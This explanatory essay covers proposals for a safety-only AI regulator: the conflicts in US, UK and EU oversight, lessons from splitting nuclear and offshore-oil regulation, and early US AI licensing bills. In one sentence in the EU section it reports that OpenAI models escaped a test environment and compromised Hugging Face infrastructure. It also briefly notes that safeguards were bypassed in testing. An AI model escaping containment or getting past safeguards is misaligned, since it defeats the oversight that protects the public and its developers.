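# Proposals for a standalone AI regulator with a safety-only mandate

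## What a safety-only AI regulator is and why some want one

A safety-only AI regulator is a proposed public body whose only legal task would be to prevent harm from the most capable AI models. Politicians, lawyers and researchers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have put forward versions of the idea. They all object that the same government departments promote, buy and regulate AI.

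The US Commerce Department, which approves exports of advanced American chips, is the clearest case. When it cleared the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, it presented the approvals as a way to promote "American AI dominance". The department also houses the office that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. In 2026, according to the news station KQ2, it used an export control order to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Another station, KEYT, reported in August that the Pentagon, a large customer for AI, also takes part in oversight, as do the Treasury and the White House cyber office.

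### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To make the term usable in law, legislators define it by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), by the developer's spending, or by what the model can do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that uses compute and capability. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would pause development above 10^25 operations and ban "superintelligent" systems, which it defines by capability. Compute is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger, and *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls thresholds based on compute alone arbitrary.

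A standalone regulator has its own statute, head and budget, and sits outside any ministry that promotes the industry it oversees. An office can have a statute and a decent budget and still not be standalone. Under the House discussion draft described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, for example, the Commerce Secretary would pick the office's director.

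A safety-only mandate is a statutory purpose limited to preventing harm, with no duty to promote growth, competitiveness or adoption. Promotion means government work to expand an industry, through funding, procurement, export support or lighter rules. A safety-only mandate does not by itself settle whether the regulator may consider costs. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the law professor Cass Sunstein wants a new commission for AI but suggests that it should generally consider costs and benefits when it writes rules, which would allow some economic considerations.

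Licensing means that nobody may train or release a model without prior permission from a public authority. A standalone regulator need not be a licensing body, though people often assume it would be. Sanders and Casar want both. Their bill would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sunstein lists licensing as a power his commission might have, but says this is unclear. An existing department can also license models, formally or informally. Beier and MacCarthy describe the current US arrangement, in which officials have blocked and cleared models case by case, as "secretive, ad hoc licensing".

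### Where oversight sits now

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026, CAISI's name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is still common.

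The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up in July 2026. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the department was merging with the business and trade department and that digital policy was going to the culture department. The Institute seems to have moved toward the centre of government. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), now writes to Parliament from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and the Cabinet Office announced the Institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yet the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November,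 still placed the Institute in the old department.

In the European Union, the AI Office oversees frontier models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also runs programmes to build up Europe's AI industry. The office's oversight has a legal basis. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI notified the office after the company's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

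### The case for separation

The argument for taking safety out of these departments has four premises:

1. A body with two goals trades one against the other.
2. Promotion has louder constituents than safety.
3. Officials make the trade out of public view.
4. A separate body with one goal would decide differently.

Two goals in one body don't necessarily conflict. To show that safety and growth do, a critic needs cases in which the same officials had to give up some of one for the other. A list of duties can't prove that, though CAISI's suggests a possible conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the office to evaluate risks such as biological and chemical weapons, and also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If the office's testers publish a finding that an American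 model has a dangerous capability, foreign regulators could use it to argue for the rules the office is supposed to resist.

Some writers defend the double role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency with a "dual mandate" to spread the benefits of frontier AI and to keep its development safe. The proposed agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology. That help is part of why countries accept the inspections. Such an incentive is useful to an international agency, which states can refuse to join, but it matters much less for a national regulator, because a company can't opt out of the law where it operates.

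The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, the economic gains from AI will probably come more from applying it than from developing it. If that is right, a growth ministry could impose strict rules on a handful of developers without giving up much growth, though ministers may not believe this.

The claim about louder constituents rests on a familiar political argument. A few companies each have a lot at stake in a rule, while the many people it protects each have only a little, so ministers hear mostly from the companies. Good evidence would include records of who met whom and, most importantly, a set of decisions where company and safety staff disagreed. The little evidence available is mixed. NIST describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center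 for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But ABC News also reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, and Cappelletti describes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as calling for more government oversight than President Trump would accept. The export control order against Anthropic did not favour industry either. This casts doubt on the idea that companies always push for lighter rules. The weaker claim that they have the staff and access to shape a rule's details, whichever direction they push in, holds up better.

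The record on secrecy is fuller, at least for the United States. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Days later the announcement vanished from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that staff were ordered to take it down and given no reason. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about removed documents and about findings on Chinese models that CAISI had refused to publish. By November the office had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. These events show secrecy, but they don't show that it hid a trade of safety for growth, since a quarrel between officials or a security worry about the findings would look much the same from outside. Proving such a trade would require internal papers or testimony from staff. A separate body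 could be just as secretive unless its statute required it to publish.

The last of the four claims, the counterfactual that a body with one goal would decide differently, is the hardest to test because nobody has yet run such a body for AI. The nearest evidence comes from industries where governments have already made the split, as the United States did for nuclear power in the 1970s. Comparing the existing AI offices gives some reason for caution. The British institute, like CAISI, developed inside a department with a strong interest in growth. Yet it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a way past its safeguards and published the result, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. An office's money, staff and political backing evidently matter, as well as which department houses it.

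Single-goal bodies may also have drawbacks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports a concern that turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator would hamper its joint research with AI companies. The paper suggests separating roles further by keeping the Institute as a source of expertise in government and having it inform an independent regulator for frontier AI companies.

### The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

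Advocates of separation can point to one clear case of a mandate shifting inside an economic ministry. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its vision in March 2024 in terms of reducing the risks of AI models. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name that dropped "safety" and added "innovation". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that governments had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Its new duties included assessing the state of international AI competition and ensuring US "dominance" of international AI standards.

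Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing a month later, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. MacKenzie's view has some support, since the center stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements, and continued testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

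Lutnick could change the office's purpose without a vote in Congress because no statute of its own defined that purpose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing the office into law would at least help insulate it from political influence. If such a law had set a safety-only purpose, a secretary who wanted to add "dominance" to the office's duties would have had to ask Congress first. But according to the press release, Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump", so it is hard to attribute the change to his department alone.

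### Independent of whom?

People who call for an "independent" AI regulator can mean at least three things: independence from industry, from the economic ministry, or from the head of government. A regulator can have any one of these without the others.

A regulator's independence from industry depends partly on who funds it. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA is funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by a federal agency. An AI version could be fully separate from the Commerce Department and still depend on money from the companies it checks. Independence also depends on access to models. The AI Security Institute has public funding, but Cavanaugh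 and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

The four premises support making the regulator independent of the economic ministry, so that it does not answer to a minister whose success depends on the industry's growth.

A regulator's independence from the head of government depends mostly on who can dismiss its leaders and for what reasons. That independence has become very hard to secure in the United States. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as leaving every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House.

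*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, describes a regulator that would be separate from the Commerce Department but still under the president. It would be a new cabinet-level agency "to safeguard the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". A board of experts would give it independent scientific advice, but would have no power beyond that. The head of a cabinet department serves at the president's pleasure, as cabinet secretaries did long before *Slaughter*. A president who preferred promoting AI could therefore appoint someone who agreed, or dismiss someone who didn't. This is a current concern because Trump, in a September 2026 post quoted by Gadinis, wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

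CAISI has been shifting in the same direction without any new law. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

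Gadinis concludes that AI standard-setters should sit outside government, with external auditors checking the companies' work. Sunstein still wants a public commission, though he thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make one independent. As a fallback, he suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove its members only for cause, but he admits that nobody could enforce that promise.

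## What happened when other industries split safety from promotion

The closest thing to a test of the case for separation began in 1974, when the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Governments later made similar splits after disasters in the North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico and Japan. The AEC's records are the most complete, and they include remarks in which officials explained why they had accepted a risk.

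### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: continuing to make nuclear weapons, encouraging a commercial nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the third job. In its official history, the NRC concludes that the three jobs were incompatible in a single agency. The NRC is hardly neutral, since the split created it, but the history gives enough detail to check that conclusion.

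In 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison sought a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before operating the plant. Harold Vance, who voted yes, said they would not ordinarily do this, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused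 to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

Vance's remark shows an official explaining that he accepted less certainty about safety to keep a programme on schedule. Nobody has yet produced similar evidence for AI. The reactor eventually ran, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.

People often describe the AEC as overruling its safety staff. That description fits the fight over research money better than the Detroit case, where the AEC's own regulatory staff recommended the permit and only the outside experts objected. In the 1960s utilities began to order much larger reactors, and the outside experts warned that a core that lost its cooling water could melt through the containment building, the structure meant to hold radiation in. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody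 had tested at anything like full scale. The AEC planned a reactor in Idaho to test them, but diverted money from that project and from other safety research to the breeder programme, over the complaints of both the regulatory staff and the outside experts.

In small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The test core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests were weak evidence about real plants. Still, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It feared that a public debate would slow reactor sales, and the news could also have weakened support in Congress for the breeder programme.

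Two internal memos from September 1972 show how concern for the industry entered a technical argument. Some containment buildings are large and strong enough to hold all the steam from an accident. Pressure-suppression containments instead absorb the steam's heat, for example in water or ice, so they can be smaller. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, the AEC safety official Stephen Hanauer (1972) judged that the smaller type's disadvantages outweighed its advantages and recommended that the AEC stop accepting it in new applications after about two years. Joseph Hendrie (1972), a senior colleague, agreed that the larger type had the advantage of "brute simplicity" but warned that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power", since it would cast doubt on plants that already had licences. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had pressure-suppression containments,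 though the loss of all power there would have tested any design.

In his reply, Hendrie may have been protecting the industry, or he may have been making the ordinary point that regulators should not upset settled designs without strong evidence. An official at a safety-only agency could have written a very similar memo. The AEC also sometimes acted against the industry's wishes. In 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, and industry representatives protested.

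### Who and what moved in 1974

Congress and the AEC tried smaller reforms first. After the Detroit permit, staff of the congressional oversight committee studied full separation and advised against it, mainly because they doubted a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the outside experts' reports, both of which the AEC had opposed. The AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963. The research money and the hidden test results came after all of these reforms.

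By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to split the AEC, but for different reasons. Critics thought it was too close to the industry. President Nixon, during an oil crisis, asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing and, presumably, do it faster.

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC. A new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over its weapons work, national laboratories and reactor development, along with research on coal, solar and other energy from other agencies. The NRC took over all the AEC's licensing and regulatory powers. About 1,970 AEC employees went to the NRC and 6,320 to ERDA, and both agencies opened on 19 January 1975.

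The White House had first proposed a much weaker change. It would have renamed the AEC, left its regulatory division as it was, and let that division rely on ERDA staff or outside contractors for safety research. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Government Operations described the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" beside the development side. In 1969, regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million the AEC spent on civilian reactor development and regulation combined. By 1974 its share had risen to 14%, so Congress and the AEC were already correcting the imbalance before the split.

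The committee insisted that the regulator have its own research office, and Congress agreed. Officials projected an operating budget of $125.4 million for the new regulator in fiscal 1975, including $53 million for safety research. ERDA kept the laboratories, but the NRC now decided what safety research it needed and paid for it. The long-delayed Idaho reactor began its nuclear accident tests in 1978 with NRC funding. Of all the changes in 1974, the regulator's control of its research money is the easiest to credit to separation itself, because managers of the breeder programme could no longer take that money.

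Congress also gave the NRC a new power to license certain demonstration reactors and waste stores belonging to ERDA, which put these government projects under outside review. It required company directors and responsible officers to report serious safety defects immediately or face a fine. Five commissioners led the agency, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one in 2025 despite this protection.

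Much else stayed the same. The NRC inherited the 1954 Act with its "adequate protection" standard, the AEC's rules and licensing boards, and a queue of applications. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. Hendrie became chairman in 1977, and a letter in the NRC's files shows that in 1980 he was still answering a senator's questions about the 1972 memos. The promotional agency changed more. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the new Department of Energy absorbed ERDA in 1977, while the NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

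### Three Mile Island

The first serious test of the split came four years later, on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and very little radiation escaped.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called for fundamental changes, above all in the attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It judged that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, an old complaint about its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). But some of the failure had nothing to do with promotion. Both agencies had assumed that a loss of coolant would most likely start with a break in a large pipe, so they paid less attention to small faults and operator error. Similar malfunctions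 had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its largest changes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data. Advocates of separation can plausibly argue that an agency that also promoted nuclear power would have resisted these reforms, but the accident would have put any regulator under great pressure to act.

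### Offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power

In July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The UK Department of Energy was responsible for getting oil out of the North Sea and for inspecting the platforms. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the department's inspections were superficial. He recommended handing the work to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991. Cullen based this recommendation more on the quality of the inspections and the Executive's experience than on proof that officials had compromised safety to produce more oil.

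Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But the government also adopted Cullen's new style of regulation, which requires each operator to submit a "safety case" showing that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. Consistent reporting of oil and gas leaks began only in 1992, after the transfer, so nobody can compare leak rates under the two regulators.

The US Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, had an even more direct conflict because it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The presidential commission that investigated found that the pursuit of revenue had taken priority over safety oversight for years, under presidents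 of both parties. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had already ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue, and the department completed the split in October 2011.

All three bodies stayed in the Interior Department, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary. The presidential commission had wanted the safety agency to be more independent, with a fixed term for its head. The early results were disappointing. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the spill.

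Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. An inquiry set up by parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had colluded. In September 2012 the government opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had five commissioners and was attached to the environment ministry. Most of its staff came from the old regulator, but the new law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

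The change in behaviour is easier to see in Japan's nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulation Authority issued stricter standards in 2013 and required every existing reactor to meet them before restarting. By the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before the Fukushima accident had restarted. That November the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Courts and local governments also held up some restarts, so the low number only partly reflects the regulator's strictness, and it doesn't measure safety.

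### How much of the change came from separation?

These four cases can't show whether separation improves safety. Three of the splits followed disasters, which change how companies and regulators behave with or without a split. Large accidents are also rare, so a decade or two without another would be likely even if the reform did nothing. Britain and Japan introduced new safety rules along with the new regulator, which makes the effect of separation hard to isolate. In all four cases many of the same officials stayed on, which could hide a benefit of separation for years.

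No major accident at a commercial US plant had forced the AEC split, so it avoids the first problem. But it also lacks an unaffected group for comparison, and within five years the Three Mile Island accident had changed the rules for everyone. The best available study would compare individual decisions before and after a split, such as how often the head of an agency rejected a safety recommendation and the reasons given. The official histories and inquiries contain no such count.

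The record offers good evidence that a body with two goals will sacrifice one for the other, sometimes in secret. The evidence that separating the goals prevents this is weaker. The offshore safety bureau's slow start suggests that a new body with old procedures can operate much as its predecessor did. The best signs that a split can change decisions are the NRC's research office and Japan's willingness to refuse a restart. Along with independence, the NRC got a research budget and Japan's regulator got a new set of standards.

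### Did the NRC stop nuclear power?

The leading objection to a safety-only regulator is that the NRC stopped new nuclear power in the United States. Blake Scholl, chief executive of the aircraft company Boom, applied this objection to AI in June 2026. If it is right, a safety-only AI regulator might achieve safety by preventing anything from being built.

Taken literally, the claim is false. The country had 43 operating reactors in mid-1974 and about 100 by the late 1980s. The NRC issued full-power licences for more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

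New reactor orders did stop. Reactor makers sold four plants in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. After a lull, orders reached about 40 in 1973, then fell below 30 in 1974 and to only a handful a year from 1975. After 1978 there were none for decades. Utilities eventually cancelled close to half of all the reactors they had ordered. The AEC's forecast of 1,000 reactors by 2000 was about ten times too high.

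Orders for nuclear plants were already falling in 1974, before the NRC opened in January 1975, and utilities had begun to cancel and postpone plants in large numbers. The obvious cause is the economy. Electricity demand had been doubling roughly every decade, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew much more slowly, while high inflation and interest rates made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for ten years. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants, which the NRC did not regulate.

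Licensing was already slow before the split, when the AEC still had a duty to promote the nuclear industry. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive was already calling the process a modern Spanish Inquisition.

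A more careful version of Scholl's objection is that the NRC rarely refused a plant outright, but kept adding requirements that raised costs until nobody wanted to build one. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, which received its operating licence in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or about $220 per kilowatt. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or over $5,200 per kilowatt. Prices in general rose a bit more than fourfold over that period, so Seabrook cost about five times as much per kilowatt in real terms. Licensing took four years from the first application for Yankee Rowe and 17 years for Seabrook.

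Seabrook is an extreme case, and it is hard to divide the blame. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new rules, including one that required evacuation plans for a ten-mile zone around each plant, and builders had to adapt to them during construction. But Massachusetts refused to take part in the planning, and the NRC changed its approach in 1988 so that it could license Seabrook anyway. At Shoreham on Long Island, the NRC granted a low-power licence, but New York State got the owner to give up the plant. The industry also caused some of the cost. Utilities had moved straight to designs of 800 megawatts or more when they had experience only with reactors of about 200, and the problems that emerged were expensive to fix.

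France is probably the best evidence on Scholl's side. It built more than 50 large reactors from the 1970s through the 1990s while its nuclear safety regulator was part of the industry ministry. But France also had one state-owned utility building a few standard designs, with strong government backing and cheap finance, while the United States had dozens of utilities ordering custom plants. France's success therefore doesn't show that the regulator's position made the difference.

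More recent American experience suggests that licensing is not the main obstacle to building reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC approved licences for more than ten large new reactors. Utilities finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Construction never began on most of the others, because cheap natural gas and the fear of similar overruns deterred their owners. Strict safety rules may account for part of Vogtle's cost, though how much is still disputed. Congress had complaints about the cost of such rules in mind in 2024 when it told the NRC to revise its stated mission.

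The NRC probably made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build, especially after 1979, but it did not cause the collapse in orders on its own, and the evidence does not link its contribution to the 1974 split. The costs came from licensing and from rule changes during construction, both of which Congress could have left with the AEC.

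## The first US designs for an AI licensing agency, 2023 to 2024

Most early American proposals for an AI agency centred on licensing. On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control.

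Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, preferred to build on existing agencies. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was open to a new agency but warned that companies would easily outmaneuver it if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

That September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. An "independent oversight body" would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. It would also track AI's effects on employment, so its remit went somewhat beyond safety. Blumenthal and Hawley did not specify who would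 lead the body, who could dismiss its leaders or what "independent" meant.

The framework never became a bill in that form. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would give the work to the Department of Energy instead. Altman moved further from the original idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI's 2026 federal blueprint would strengthen CAISI but, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would not let the government's evaluator block a release.

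### The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act

The most complete design of the period came from the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, which posted a full model bill in March 2024. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) linked the text to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy the State Department had commissioned to study the risks. A month later the group promoted the bill in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where it argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the danger alone.

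The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration outside the existing departments. The president would appoint its administrator with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI shares or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. To compete for staff, the agency could pay 150% of normal government salaries in many posts.

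The bill's stated primary purpose is to reduce "major security risks from frontier AI systems", which comes close to a safety-only mandate. The main exception is that, for open-source models, officials would have to weigh the benefits of openness as well as the risks.

How much a developer had to do would depend on the agency's level of concern about the model:

| Level of concern | What puts a model there | What the developer must do |
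|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, and a small chance of a dangerous capability | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's weights and deployment |
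| Extremely high | The agency would write a definition within 12 months | Meet special deployment rules, which the agency would write within 30 months |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.)

For the top level, the bill lists factors the agency should consider, including whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thinks almost no system could meet such tests today, so the top level would amount to a ban, with the agency choosing the threshold.

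### One model's route through the permits

Suppose a start-up plans a chatbot with 70 billion parameters (weights) and 7 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10^24 in total, which makes the model medium-concern. The start-up registers who is training the model, where, for what purpose and with how much compute, and then begins training.

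In the third month, the model scores 82% on one of the bill's benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, above the limit of 80%. The start-up must stop training and report the score, and its model is now classed as high-concern.

To resume, the start-up needs one permit for its particular cluster of chips and another for the training run. The hardware application covers cybersecurity, physical theft and checks on customers. The training application is harder, because the start-up has to state the highest capabilities it intends, explain why those are safe, offer a theory that predicts how they will develop, and say when it would halt if the predictions failed. Applicants also get credit for a demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities, but this start-up has just failed to forecast those of its own model.

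A panel of three officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, decides each application. The administrator appoints the judges, and the agency picks a panel at random for each case. Private technical evaluators help the panel, which has 60 days to approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The panel scores the plans against rubrics, but the agency would write the scoring rules later, so the start-up can't tell from the bill what score it needs. In this example, the panel lets training resume with a cap on compute and an outside audit.

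Once the model is finished, the start-up needs permission to hold the weights and to deploy them. For deployment, the panel considers evidence that the model stays aligned under plausible conditions, plans to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could spread by itself or help someone make a biological weapon. If the panel refuses, the start-up can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Any permit it receives covers one version of the model and one set of users, and a substantial change to either requires a new application.

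If the start-up applied for the permits one after another and all four panels used their full 60 days, the reviews would take 240 days, before any appeal. The start-up could probably overlap some of the applications. Developers of simple, specialised systems such as weather forecasters would avoid most of this process by filing a fast-track form of under two pages.

Mowshowitz objects that the bill gives a company several chances to overturn a refusal, even though wrongly approving a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one. The bill partly addresses this objection. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough.

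### Emergency powers and the end of the bill

The bill would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt all frontier AI development. Developers who defied an emergency order, or trained a model after the agency refused a permit, would risk 10 to 25 years in prison.

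The administrator could also act before the president did. Neil Chilson wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that this one official could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe (2024), the head of the Center for AI Policy, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. He did not dispute the power itself, and two months is still a long time for one official to be able to close an industry.

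They also disagreed about how much the bill covered. Chilson wrote that it would govern weather forecasting, while Green-Lowe said it explicitly exempted weather models. The fast-track form suggests that both slightly overstated their case. Green-Lowe's short letter did not address two of Chilson's other complaints. Chilson had objected that the administrator could tighten rules much more easily than loosen them, and that the agency would fund itself from the fees and fines it imposed, which would give it a reason to impose more and free it from Congress's control of its budget.

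When Chilson wrote, the bill had no sponsor in Congress. A year after announcing the bill, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a milder successor. It kept a federal body, now called the Frontier AI Administration, but had independent auditors check a developer's safeguards first. It also exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. The Center for AI Policy has since run out of funding and ceased most of its operations.

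### From Romney's menu to an office in the Commerce Department

One of the people Mowshowitz consulted knew how bills become law and had one big objection, which was to the new agency. This person thought an existing agency would better handle the administration, expertise and enforcement that the bill required. Mowshowitz saw the point but thought a new agency might move faster, attract better people and build its own culture.

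In April 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and fellow senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that dealt only with extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers of the largest models would need a licence before release, and riskier models would get narrower licences. The senators gave Congress four options for the overseer: a coordinating body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency.

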